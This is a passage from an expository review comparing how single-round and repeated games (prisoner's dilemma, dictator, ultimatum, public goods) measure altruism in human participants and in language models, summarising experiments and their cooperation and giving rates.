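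With a grim-trigger partner, a selfish player should stop cooperating when δ falls from 0.9 to 0.4. A player with α = 0.2 should keep cooperating, and one with α above 2/3 should cooperate at every δ. Dal Bó found in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* that people's behaviour changed with the prospect of later rounds much as theory predicts. A player who never responds to δ is harder to interpret, because it may care a great deal about the partner or may not be considering the future at all.

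If the partner defects in every round, a player who cooperates gets 1 point less each round than by defecting, and the partner gets 4 more. A selfish player may cooperate briefly to try to win the partner over, but it should stop once it no longer expects this to work. A reciprocator should stop too, while a player with an α above 1/4 should continue. The later rounds are therefore more informative than the early ones. The experimenter can also remove any hope of influencing the partner by telling the player that the partner's moves are fixed in advance.

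The table shows what five players would do in each case:

| Player | Known last round, after steady cooperation | δ falls from 0.9 to 0.4, grim-trigger partner | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Defects | Stops cooperating | Soon defects |
| α = 0.2 | Defects | Keeps cooperating | Soon defects |
| Strong reciprocator | Cooperates | Keeps cooperating | Soon defects |
| α = 0.8 | Cooperates | Keeps cooperating | Keeps cooperating |
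| Always cooperates from habit | Cooperates | Keeps cooperating | Keeps cooperating |

The reciprocator and the strong altruist behave differently only against the constant defector, and the strong altruist behaves the same as a habitual cooperator in every column. Changing the payoffs can distinguish the altruist from the habitual cooperator. With Pal and colleagues' payoffs and a partner whose moves are fixed, a player with α = 0.8 cooperates when it must give up 5 points to give the partner 10, but not when it must give up 9. A habitual cooperator cooperates in both cases.

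### What only repeated play can show

Repetition makes α harder to measure, but it also shows how a player treats someone it has played with before. Pal and colleagues told five language models that they would interact with another agent over several rounds. They asked each model 50 times for its first move, and 50 times for its next move after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. Four of the models cooperated on the first move all 50 times and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 41 times, so the models would have looked almost the same from their first moves alone.

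The models responded very differently to defection. After both players had defected, Claude Sonnet 4 always cooperated again, Llama-3.3-70B did so 28 times and GPT-4o never did. After the model itself had defected on a cooperating partner, Llama cooperated 49 times, GPT-5 27 times and Gemini once. After the partner had defected on a cooperating model, only Llama cooperated again, in 13 of the 50 trials.

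These responses are reciprocal and forgiving, but a selfish player could also respond this way. The prompt defined the models' final reward as their total points, and returning to cooperation may restore a relationship that earns them more points. *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games* (Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, 2014) distinguishes leniency (waiting for several defections before punishing) from forgiveness (cooperating again after punishing). In that paper's experiment, the computer sometimes reversed a player's move at random, and lenient players earned high payoffs when cooperation was valuable.

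Self-interest is a less likely explanation when a player keeps cooperating with a partner that always defects, particularly if the player knows it can't change the partner's behaviour. In a single round, cooperating with a defector means giving up only 1 point, which a player might do out of politeness or by mistake. Over 20 rounds, a player that keeps cooperating gives up 20 points, and the partner gets 80 more. The player also sees after every round that it has received nothing in return, so the experimenter can observe whether it keeps giving and, if it stops, how many points it gave up first.

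## What did experiments on people find when they compared the two designs?

Economists have had similar groups of people play single-round and repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Some people cooperated even in a single round, which they would not have done if they cared only about their own money. Whether they would meet the same partner again also made a substantial difference, so strong concern for others can't be the only reason people cooperate.

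### Changing partners and fixed partners

Cooper and colleagues compared the two designs with students at the University of Iowa. Forty of them played 20 single-round games, each with a different partner. The researchers ordered the pairings so that a player's choice could not affect, even indirectly, anyone they would meet later. Another 30 students played a series of single-round games for practice and then two ten-round games, each with one fixed partner. Players earned 800 points each if both cooperated and 350 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 1,000 and the other earned nothing. Each point added one chance in a thousand of winning a dollar.

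Over the last ten single-round games, the students cooperated 22 percent of the time. With a fixed partner, they cooperated 52 percent of the time in the first ten-round game and 57 percent in the second.

In Andreoni and Miller's 1993 experiment, each participant made 200 choices. Some played 20 ten-round games, with the same partner throughout each game, and others played 200 single rounds with changing partners. *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) summarises the results. They appear below with those of Cooper and colleagues and of Dal Bó, who used shorter games. In all three experiments, the players knew how long the repeated games would last. The single-round figures come from players who had already had some practice.

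| Experiment | Single-round games | First round of repeated game | Last round of repeated game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreoni and Miller, 10 rounds | under 30% | over 60% | under 10% |
| Cooper and colleagues, 10 rounds | 22% | over 50% | 23% |
| Dal Bó, 4 rounds | 10% | 35% | 11% |
| Dal Bó, 2 rounds | 10% | 13% | 7% |

People cooperated far more at the start of a repeated game than in a single-round game, except in the two-round games. By the last round, cooperation had fallen to about the single-round level or below it, so most of the extra cooperation depended on having rounds left to play.

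Cooperation also depended on what people believed about their partners. In two further versions of Andreoni and Miller's experiment, players knew that their partner might be a computer playing tit-for-tat. Embrey and colleagues report that people cooperated more when the chance of this was 50 percent than when it was 0.1 percent, as the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues predicts.

### A longer game or an open future?

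People might cooperate more in repeated games because the games are longer, without thinking about what a partner could do to them later. Dal Bó tested this with 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. In half of the sessions, someone rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game continued. In the other half, the game had a fixed length equal to the average length of the random games. Both kinds of game had the same expected length at the start, but only in the random games could any round be followed by another.

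When games averaged four rounds (δ = 0.75), 46 percent of players cooperated in the first round if the ending was random and 35 percent if it was fixed. By the fourth round, cooperation had fallen to 35 percent and 11 percent. When games averaged two rounds (δ = 0.5), first-round cooperation was 31 percent with a random ending and 13 percent with a fixed one. Overestimating the length of the random games can't explain the difference. When Dal Bó asked people in a separate experiment to estimate the length of such a game, 93 percent gave the correct number or a lower one.

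He also used two sets of payoffs. Both paid 100 points for defecting on a cooperator and 10 for cooperating with a defector. Mutual cooperation paid 65 points and mutual defection 35 in the first set, compared with 75 and 45 in the second. A selfish player with a grim-trigger partner needs a δ of at least 0.54 to cooperate under the first set and 0.45 under the second. Two selfish players can therefore sustain cooperation at δ = 0.5 only under the second set.

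Dal Bó reports how often both players, one player or neither cooperated. These cooperation rates follow from his figures for the random-ending sessions:

| Points for mutual cooperation and mutual defection | Single round | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 65 and 35 | 13% | 17% |
| 75 and 45 | 7% | 32% |

The first set of payoffs produced more cooperation than the second in a single round, but less once the game could continue. In a single round most partners defected, and cooperating with a defector requires an α above 0.38 under the first set but above 0.64 under the second. A small number of altruists would therefore produce more cooperation under the first set. Once the game could continue, self-interest supported cooperation under the second set. The single-round difference is only suggestive, because it is small and different people played under each set. But a researcher who wanted to know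 which payoffs brought out more kindness would have reached opposite conclusions from the two designs.

### What remains in a single round

Cooper and colleagues tried to estimate from the single-round games how many of their 40 players were altruists. They assumed that an altruist gets a fixed bonus from cooperating, whatever the partner gains, which is closer to warm glow than to α. They classified players who cooperated in more than half of the last ten games as altruists and those who cooperated in fewer than half as selfish, and treated a player's choices that departed from their usual one as mistakes.

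By this rule, five players (12.5 percent) were altruists, 34 were selfish and one was exactly in between. Only one player cooperated all ten times. The players classed as selfish usually defected, but they still made 48 of the 89 cooperative choices. As a result, the overall cooperation rate of 22 percent was nearly twice the estimated share of altruists.

The estimate also depends on the payoffs. A player who correctly expected 22 percent of partners to cooperate would need an α of about 0.46 to cooperate too, so someone with an α of 0.3 would have defected and counted as selfish. Cooper and colleagues point out that some of the "mistakes" may also have been sensible responses to changing beliefs, because with these payoffs a moderately altruistic player should cooperate only if the partner is likely enough to cooperate as well.

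Other experiments give similar estimates. Andreoni and Miller found that people with changing partners kept cooperating at a fairly steady rate through 200 single-round games. A simple mistake is unlikely to last that long, and they concluded that a significant number of participants were altruistic. Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund (2007), in *Altruism in Experiments*, put that share at about 20 percent.

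In Dal Bó's single-round games, however, cooperation fell from about 26 percent of players in the first game to between 5 and 7 percent by the tenth. Players may have come to understand the game better, or they may have been conditional cooperators who stopped once they saw how often others defected. In the second case, their first choice reflected optimism about other players as well as goodwill. Either way, someone who plays only once may look more altruistic than the same person would after ten games.

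One way to check for mistakes is to have people play against a computer, so that cooperating can't help another person. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) did this with repeated prisoner's dilemmas in *Facing the Grim Truth*. They told participants that the computer would play grim trigger and explained what that meant, so participants didn't have to guess its strategy. With the payoffs in this experiment, a player maximising their own points should cooperate in every round if δ is above 0.5 and defect in every round if it is below.

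At δ = 0.1, cooperating throughout earns about 83 points on average and defecting earns about 123. Yet 10 percent of one group of students, 15 percent of another and 26 percent of online workers cooperated in the first round. These rates are close to those in the single-round games between people. The payoffs and participants differed, and δ was not quite zero, so one can't simply subtract the rates. Still, the comparison makes it hard to treat the 10 percent in Dal Bó's single-round games as evidence of concern for others.

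Between 40 and 54 percent of players in each group also cooperated at least once after defecting in the same game. By then the computer was certain to defect in every remaining round, so cooperating earned 15 points instead of 30 and had no later benefit. Duffy and colleagues suggest that people who only partly understand the problem do what usually works in similar situations outside the laboratory. This habit could also produce cooperation in games with other people.

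At δ = 0.7, about three-quarters of the students and of the online workers cooperated with the computer in the first round, even though nobody else could benefit.

### Neither altruism nor reputation alone

The reputation and altruism models each predict a pattern over ten rounds, and Cooper and colleagues compared both patterns with what their pairs did.

The tested version of the reputation model predicts that cooperation should start at almost 70 percent and fall below 10 percent by the fifth round, but actual cooperation stayed above 50 percent through the ninth. Only 3 of the 30 pairs behaved as the model predicts throughout. In the others, someone cooperated after an earlier defection or cooperated in the last round.

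Altruism without reputation-building fails for a different reason. If selfish players always defected, lasting cooperation would occur only when two altruists met. More than 70 percent of players would then have to be altruists for half of all choices after the first round to be cooperative. But by Cooper and colleagues' formula, selfish players do better to cooperate too once about 8 percent of partners are altruists. With more than 70 percent, they would therefore cooperate at first, which contradicts the assumption that they defect from the start.

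A mixture of the two, with some altruists and some selfish players who imitate them, fitted about 30 percent of pairs. This is an improvement, but it leaves most of the behaviour unexplained.

Experience also changes when people stop cooperating. Embrey and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment by Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker in which people played 25 ten-round games. The round in which they intended to defect moved earlier, from about 9.2 in the thirteenth game to 7.4 in the last. In Andreoni and Miller's fixed-partner games, the first defection moved later with practice, from before the second round to after the fifth. In the main paper, *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Embrey and colleagues call the evidence on whether experience reduces cooperation inconclusive. The number of rounds for which someone cooperates can therefore rise or fall with practice,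 without any change in how much they care about the other player.

Some people kept cooperating even after very long experience with the game. Mao and colleagues had 94 online workers play up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. According to Embrey and colleagues, about 40 percent of the players were conditional cooperators who never defected first, even when this cost them a significant amount of money. Confusion is unlikely to explain this after so many games. Since these players responded to defection, their behaviour looks more like reciprocity than like a constant α.

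### Choosing for the last round in advance

Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, explain why the gap between single-round and repeated cooperation may not be entirely strategic. A person may cooperate less with strangers because there is no future reward, or because they want to cooperate only with cooperators and expect strangers to defect. Someone with the second reason is a conditional cooperator and has no strategic motive, but behaves the same way as someone with the first. A drop in cooperation in the last round has the same two explanations.

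In their experiment, with 180 participants at Tilburg University, one player in each pair moved first, so the second could respond to that choice instead of guessing it. Mutual cooperation earned each player 22 points and mutual defection 15, while defecting on a cooperator earned 33 and left the partner with 10. After each round there was a 60 percent chance of another. In the main version, with 30 pairs, second movers made four decisions before each round. They chose how to respond to cooperation and to defection, both if the game would continue and if this round was the last. The computer then applied the decision that matched what happened.

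A second mover who returns cooperation only while the game continues is cooperating strategically, because nothing else differs between the two cases. The second movers' choices fell into these patterns:

| Pattern | While the game continues | In the last round | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | Defects | Defects | 44% |
| Builds a reputation | Returns cooperation | Defects | 33% |
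| Strong reciprocity | Returns cooperation | Returns cooperation | 6% |
| Always cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | 5% |
| Other combinations | | | 13% |

Reputation-building accounted for 57 percent of the cooperative actions that second movers actually took, unconditional cooperation for 17 percent and strong reciprocity for 14 percent. Only the last-round decisions distinguished reputation-builders from strong reciprocators.

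The same decisions also put limits on α. In the last round, a second mover who returns cooperation gives up 11 points and the first mover gains 12, which requires an α above 0.92. If the first mover has defected, a second mover who cooperates gives up 5 points and the first mover gains 18, so an α above 0.28 is enough. Someone with an α between these values should therefore cooperate in the last round only if the first mover defected. Only 1 percent of the second movers' last-round plans followed this pattern. In 78 percent they defected either way, and in 16 percent they cooperated only if the first mover had cooperated.

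Hardly anyone behaved like a moderate altruist with a fixed α. Some of the 78 percent may still have cared somewhat about others. They may have cared less about a partner who had just defected, and found 11 points too much to give up even for one who cooperated. The plans to return cooperation suggest that people's concern often depended on how their partner had behaved.

Making plans for several cases might encourage people to treat the last round differently, so Reuben and Suetens tested for this with two control groups. In one, players learned before choosing whether the round was the last. In the other, second movers also saw the first mover's choice before making their own. Outcomes did not differ significantly among the three versions.

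First movers' choices were harder to interpret. In 42 percent of their plans, they cooperated if the game would continue and defected if it would not. Some may have been selfish, while others may have expected second movers to defect. Reuben and Suetens attribute 19 of the 33 percentage points by which cooperation fell in the last round to first movers' expectations, and the other 14 to second movers who had been cooperating strategically. A last-round defection by someone who doesn't know what their partner will do is therefore weak evidence that their earlier cooperation was selfish.

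The proportion of reputation-builders is also specific to this game. The chance of another round (δ) was 0.6, just below the 0.61 that two players known to be selfish would need to sustain cooperation. Building a reputation earned 48.0 points on average, almost the same as constant defection would have earned (48.1). With more expected rounds, strategic cooperation would have earned more points and might have been more common.

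### Do generous people cooperate more?

If cooperation in repeated games came from altruism, people who gave more in a dictator game should also cooperate more. Dreber and colleagues compared the two in the same people, using their repeated prisoner's dilemma with random errors. Dictator giving was correlated with cooperation only when the payoffs could not support cooperation between selfish players.

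Dreber and colleagues conclude that people cooperate in repeated games mainly to earn more over the whole game, and that altruism explains little of the variation in how they play. However, a person with an α of 0.1 and a person with an α of 0.9 would both give nothing in an ordinary dictator game, so that game could miss differences in altruism that matter in a repeated game.

Other evidence suggests that generosity is a fairly stable trait. In *Humans display a 'cooperative phenotype' that is domain general and temporally stable*, Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) found that people who gave up money for others in one game tended to do so in other games, and that the pattern persisted when the same people played again months later. Later studies in other populations have found similar correlations in how people play the dictator game, trust game, prisoner's dilemma and public goods game.

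The two findings are compatible, because a stable inclination to help can show up in several single-round games and still have little influence once helping also pays. The correlations are good evidence that gifts aren't just responses to the wording of each game, but weaker evidence about motive. People would be consistent across games if they followed a norm of sharing, enjoyed giving, or didn't understand that defecting pays more. Habits from everyday life, where people usually meet again, could also carry over into single-round games.

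### Reading a cooperation rate

Andreoni and colleagues describe altruism as the part of behaviour that no specified ulterior motive can explain, so experimenters have to find it by ruling out other explanations. The human studies show that a single round can do this only partly. It rules out rewards in later rounds as a motive, but mistakes can still make people look more altruistic than they are, and pessimism about the partner can make them look less so. The single-round design measures α best when the player has had some practice and already knows what the partner will do.

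Cooperation in the early rounds of a repeated game is a poor measure of α whenever cooperating serves the player's own interest. It depends on δ, the payoffs and beliefs about the partner, and people cooperate readily even with a computer. The last round is more useful, particularly when the player knows the partner's choice before responding, but it often measures reciprocity towards that partner rather than concern for whoever benefits.

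The small numbers of altruists in these experiments also reflect how much people had to give up in the games. In the last round of Reuben and Suetens's game, second movers needed an α above 0.92 to return cooperation, and they planned to return it about a fifth of the time. In Cox's one-way transfer, an α of 1/3 was enough for a sender to give, and 19 of the 30 senders gave something to a stranger who could not repay them.

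## How generous are language models when there is only one round?

In single-round dictator games, many language models give away close to half of the money. People give about 28 percent on average, according to the 2011 meta-analysis that *Benevolent Dictators?* uses as its human benchmark. Experimenters noticed as early as 2023 that ChatGPT 3.5 leaned towards fair splits. Results vary more in more recent experiments. Some models give almost nothing, and one went from giving nearly half to giving an eighth when only the size of the sum changed.

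### Dictator and ultimatum offers

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a share of a sum to a responder, who accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing, so even a selfish proposer has a reason to offer something, while a selfish dictator has none. Comparing offers in the two games helps separate strategic giving from other giving, much as Cox's comparison did for the investment game.

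Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, ran both games with ten models between February 2025 and January 2026. They used five sums from 20 to 200,000 rupees and asked each model for 300 decisions per sum in each game. The averages below weight the five sums equally:

| Model | Dictator: average share given | Dictator: range across sums | Ultimatum: average share offered |
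|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 13–47% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 13–34% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 6–21% | 25% |
| Opus 4.1 | 3% | 0–10% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | about 0% | 4% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 48–50% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 43–48% | 35% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 20–50% | 37% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 25–47% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 0.5–14% | 2% |

(The identifiers that Polachek and colleagues list for "GPT-5.1" and "Opus 4.1" are those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, so those two rows probably describe the latter models.)

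The first five models in the table gave less when the other player could not reject the offer. The drop was clearest for Opus 4.1, which offered 19 percent when the other player could reject the offer and gave 3 percent otherwise, so most of its ultimatum offer looks strategic. GPT-5.1 still gave about a third when the other player could not reject it, so altruism, a fairness norm or habit would have to explain much more of its giving.

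The other five models gave more as dictators than they offered as proposers. This is hard to reconcile with any stable preference over the final amounts, because someone who would give half to a powerless receiver should offer at least half to a responder who can punish a low offer. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models fail to distinguish the two games. Their ultimatum prompt also includes a long argument that a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer. A proposer convinced by that argument would have no strategic reason to offer more than it gave as a dictator, but it would have no reason to offer less either. GPT-4 gave 49 percent as a dictator and offered only 22 percent as a proposer.

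The prompts limit what we can conclude about altruism from these figures. Both describe a single decision with payment after the experiment ends, but neither states that there is only one round. Both also state that "a proposer should offer the minimum possible amount" to leave with the most money. This wording follows a 2011 experiment in India, whose designers wanted low offers so they could see how responders reacted. It is close to an order to maximise one's own payoff, so a model that gives nothing may only be following the prompt.

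The prompts also include a request to answer "as if you are human", so a gift may be a guess about what a person would do. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. In one ultimatum trial, that reasoning alternated between the instructions' argument for offering 1 rupee out of 20, the request for a human answer, and real experiments in which, according to the model's output, people often reject offers below 20 percent. The model finally offered 5 rupees, and none of its reasoning concerned what the money would do for the responder.

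### When the model can also take

Researchers at the Higher School of Economics in Perm had ten American, Chinese and Russian models play the ordinary dictator game and a version in which the dictator could also take money from the other player. The Russian news site Rambler reports that the models gave 41 to 68 percent more than people did. If people give 28 to 30 percent of the sum, the models gave roughly 40 to 50 percent. GPT-4-mini and Qwen were the most generous, while Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and LLaMA behaved most like people.

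When taking was possible, the models took money 29 percent less often than people, and took less when they did. In List's experiment, many people who would otherwise have given money took it when they had the option, which suggested that people had given mainly to avoid the most selfish choice available. That explanation is less likely for the models, since they took less. In these games, as in List's, a player with any α below 1 should take as much as it can. A model that leaves the money alone therefore either cares more about a stranger than about itself or, more plausibly, follows a rule against taking what belongs to someone else.

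The researchers also examined the models' explanations and found that larger gifts went with words such as "trust", "fairness" and "equality", and smaller ones with "rationality". This is weak evidence about motive, since a model that has learned to connect fairness with even splits would produce both the word and the split. Petr Parshakov, who led the project, describes the behaviour as looking altruistic within the task, because he believes neural networks have no preferences or motives of their own. The experiment did not test that claim, but his description fits what it measured. Rambler's account does not include the prompts, which would show whether the models had reason to expect another round.

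In a companion experiment, Parshakov, Paklina and colleagues (2026), in *Гендерные различия в игре диктатора* ("Gender differences in the dictator game"), had five models, including GPT-5 and Grok-4, divide 10 dollars while playing various people. The models gave 3.57 dollars on average with male profiles and 4.18 with female profiles. In the 1998 human experiment on which this one was based, men gave 0.82 dollars and women gave 1.60. The difference between the sexes ran in the same direction, but the models gave two to four times as much as the people did. Because the models' gifts depended on the sex of the assigned character, they are better evidence of what the models have learned about people than of how much the models value the other player's money.

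### Wording, stakes and whose money it is

*Benevolent Dictators?* (November 2025) gave eight models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku and Grok 3 Mini, ten neutral versions of the task, ten times each. A typical version instructs the model to assume it has 10 dollars and decide how to split them between itself and a participant. It does not mention rounds or instruct the model to earn as much as possible, so it avoids pushing the model towards selfishness but leaves it to assume that there are no later rounds.

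Most models' answers centred on an even split under nearly every variation. When they departed from it, they usually gave more than half, and Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money. Only Qwen leaned noticeably towards keeping it. The models answered in free text and then converted their own answers into numbers, so a model that confused the amount kept with the amount given could make a selfish split look generous. That error could not affect the even splits, because the two amounts are equal.

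The experiment also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message. Short prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference. Longer ones, copied from commercial chat products, sometimes had a large effect. The instructions from DeepSeek's product made the DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Llama models more generous, while those from Claude's product had no significant effect on any model. These instructions were not written to influence giving in a dictator game, so a developer who changes them for other reasons may change how much an agent gives away without knowing it. Zhang and colleagues prompt for generosity or selfishness more directly, by adding the single word "generous" or "selfish" to the description of the decision maker.

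The amount and the name of its unit also affected how much some models gave. DeepSeek and Claude stayed near an even split whether they were dividing dollars, litres of water or kilograms of rice. Gemini gave away much more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". It also became more generous as the amount increased, whereas people tend to become less generous.

The effect of stakes was equally irregular in the experiments of Polachek and colleagues. In the dictator game, GPT-5.1 gave 46 percent of 20 rupees, 13 percent of 2,000 and 47 percent of 200,000. Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half in all 300 trials at three of the five sums, and exactly a fifth in all 300 at 2,000 rupees. It is hard to see how concern for the receiver would produce this pattern. Because Sonnet's answers were identical, 300 trials with one model are not comparable to a sample of 300 people and mainly show how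 consistently the model answers one prompt.

Even repeating an instruction can change how much a model offers. The ultimatum prompt already opened by asking the model to answer as a human. When Polachek and colleagues repeated this request near the end, offers rose by about 30 percentage points for Kimi K1.5, 21 for Opus 4.1 and 15 for GPT-4, but fell by about 7 for Sonnet 4.5.

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) tested six models in the ultimatum game, using short prompts that set no goal and did not mention rounds. Sometimes the model divided the money on its own behalf, and sometimes it advised a person who was dividing theirs. On average, GPT-5 mini offered 7.5 percent of the money and the small Llama 3.2 offered 68 percent. Caution alone can't explain an offer well above half, because half would almost certainly be accepted.

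The larger Llama 3.3 shows how such offers can mislead. According to Araujo and Uhlig's regression, it offered another AI about 92 percent of 10 dollars when it played for itself, but advised a person to offer only about 20 percent. If money is worth nothing to the model, giving it away doesn't reveal an altruistic weight. The advice is more relevant to most practical uses, in which an agent spends its user's money. GPT-5 mini, the DeepSeek model and the small Llama were also less generous when advising, though by much smaller margins.

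### What reasoning does to giving

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared three ordinary models with three counterparts, made by the same companies, that reason at length before answering. Each model played each game 100 times.

In the dictator game, the model had 100 points and its partner had none. In the other two games, each player started with 100 points and either gave them all or kept them all. In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner received twice what the player gave. In the public goods game, contributions were doubled and split equally among four players, so a player who contributed lost 50 points and the other three gained 150 in total.

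| Model | Dictator game: share given | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | Public goods game: contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| *Giving pays if α is above* | *1* | *1/2* | *1/3* |

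All three reasoning models gave less than their counterparts in every game. The models in each pair may also differ in other aspects of their training, so Li and Shirado varied how much a single model, GPT-4o, reasoned in the public goods game. It contributed in 96 percent of trials when it answered directly and in 33 percent when it first had to write out 15 steps. Asking it to reflect on its answer and respond again reduced cooperation by 57.7 percent, although the request itself may imply that the first answer was wrong.

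Li and Shirado did not tell the models to maximise their points. In one five-step example, GPT-4o still ended by considering how to "ensure self-interest", a goal it had introduced itself. *Sparks of Rationality* similarly found that models with reasoning switched on default to maximising expected gains when the task sets no goal. Reasoning may override a concern for others that shapes quick answers. Alternatively, it may lead a model to work out the payoffs for the first time and treat the game as a textbook problem with a selfish solution. In that case, the quick answers would never have been good evidence of concern for others.

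The table somewhat supports the idea that working out the payoffs matters. The reasoning models still gave between 28 and 42 percent in the dictator game, which requires almost no calculation. Their cooperation collapsed in the games where a player has to compare several outcomes to see that keeping the points earns more.

These results are harder to interpret because the prompts weren't strictly single-round. Li and Shirado asked for one decision but told the models that "future interaction" was uncertain, so GPT-4o may have cooperated partly in case it met the same partner again. The reasoning models had the same opportunity to cooperate strategically and seldom took it, so the wording is a bigger problem for the high figures than for the low ones.

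In a ten-round version of the public goods game, all-GPT-4o groups kept contributing at a very high rate, while all-o1 groups contributed about 20 percent of the time. In mixed groups, GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on and o1 contributed more. A fixed α can't produce either change, because contributing takes the same number of points from the player and helps the others as much whatever the others do. GPT-4o's 96 percent in a single decision therefore reflects some mixture of goodwill and expectations about others, and those expectations fell when the other players kept their points.

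### Is an even split generous?

Two models that gave in dictator games rarely cooperated in prisoner's dilemmas. DeepSeek-V3 gave away 49 percent as a dictator but cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas. The reasoning model o1 gave something in 84 percent of its dictator games but cooperated in 16 percent of its prisoner's dilemmas. These results contradict the simple formula, by which a model that gives anything in a dictator game has an α above 1 and should cooperate readily in games where giving costs less.

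A dislike of unequal outcomes explains this better. When a dictator who has all the points gives one to someone with none, the gap between them shrinks by 2. A player whose aversion to being ahead (b in the earlier formula) is over 1/2 therefore gives until the shares are equal. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players start out equal. If a player expects its partner to keep the 100 points, keeping its own preserves that equality, while giving them away would leave it with 0 points and its partner with 300.

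But a model would make the same choices if it had learned that people should divide a windfall in half. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) found that people rate an even split as the most appropriate choice in the dictator game, whether the dictator is a human or a language model. A model trained on human writing, and then on human ratings of its answers, would have many chances to learn that standard. Li and Shirado suggest that training on ratings favours cooperative answers, and Araujo and Uhlig suspect that it sometimes overcorrects towards politeness. Neither paper compares a model before and after this training, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

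Models may also overestimate how generous people are. In *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models*, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol tested how well models predict the way people weigh their own interest against other people's. They found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o underestimate people's self-interest and overestimate their altruism. These two models gave the most in Polachek and colleagues' dictator game, where the prompt asked for a human answer, so the amounts they gave could have been predictions of what a person would give.

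In half of the trials, Polachek and colleagues also told the models that they already had 493 rupees. A player that wanted equal outcomes should then have offered more, or at least no less, unless it assumed the other player was equally rich. In the ultimatum game, nine of the ten models offered less, and GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 cut their offers by about 15 percentage points. Wealth had made no significant difference to the human participants' offers. The models' lower offers count against a consistent concern for equality, at least in those models, and don't fit a fixed habit of offering half either.

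Models also differ in how firmly they hold to an even split. DeepSeek-R1 gave 28 percent under Li and Shirado's neutral prompt and practically nothing under Polachek and colleagues' prompt, which points out the most profitable choice. GPT-4o gave 50 percent and 46 percent, respectively. It stayed close to an even split despite a strong hint to be selfish, which makes its behaviour more predictable but does not show whether the receiver's gain influenced its choice.

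Learning to share from training does not by itself rule out altruism in a model, since people learn to share too. The test is whether the gift changes with how much the recipient gets out of it. An even split of ordinary dollars can't show this, but Andreoni and Miller's varied prices could. A model that merely halves its tokens passes 20 out of 40 at every price, while a player who wants equal payoffs and one with an α of 1 both change the number they pass as the price changes, in opposite directions.

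## What changes when language models play repeated rounds?

Repetition can make language models cooperate far more, even when each model is told to earn as many points as it can for itself. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four games, both for a single round and repeatedly with the same partners. On their scale, 0 is the average payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the average when everyone cooperates. The models scored 0.072 in a single round and 0.587 with repetition.

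### Cooperating to score more points

The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning. In the repeated games, the prompt stated an 80 percent chance of another round (δ = 0.8) and listed the moves from up to three previous rounds. In the single-round games, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its points about 80 percent of the time.

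Every prompt gives the model the objective "to maximize your total points". In a single round, that objective requires defecting, so a score near 0 doesn't show that these models have an α near 0. When Li and Shirado set no goal, GPT-4o nearly always cooperated.

The increase under repetition is easier to interpret. The goal was the same in both designs, but repetition let partners respond in later rounds, so the rise from 0.072 to 0.587 is good evidence of strategic cooperation. The models' written reasoning is consistent with this. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort it into 15 kinds of justification, and the most common were maximising the model's own payoff and finding the best reply to a rational partner. The models almost never cited a wish for equal outcomes.

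They also simulated a population in which users gradually switch to the models that score highest. This switching drove out the more cooperative models in the single-round games, but raised the average score to 0.992 in the repeated games. Competition for points can thus favour cooperation without requiring any concern for others.

The benefit of repetition varied a good deal between games. These scores follow from the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report:

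| Game | Single round | Repeated with the same partners |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, both players choosing at once | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| Traveller's dilemma (two sellers can undercut each other) | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Public goods game, three players | 0.03 | 0.33 |

With the payoffs used here, the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game have the same thresholds for cooperation. In a single round of either game, cooperating is the better choice for a player with an α above 1/2. If the others play grim trigger, a selfish player should cooperate in either game when δ is at least 0.5. Yet the models scored 0.77 in one game and 0.33 in the other, so neither a fixed α nor a correct calculation of future payoffs explains their behaviour in both. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of the public goods game, even though more rounds were likely.

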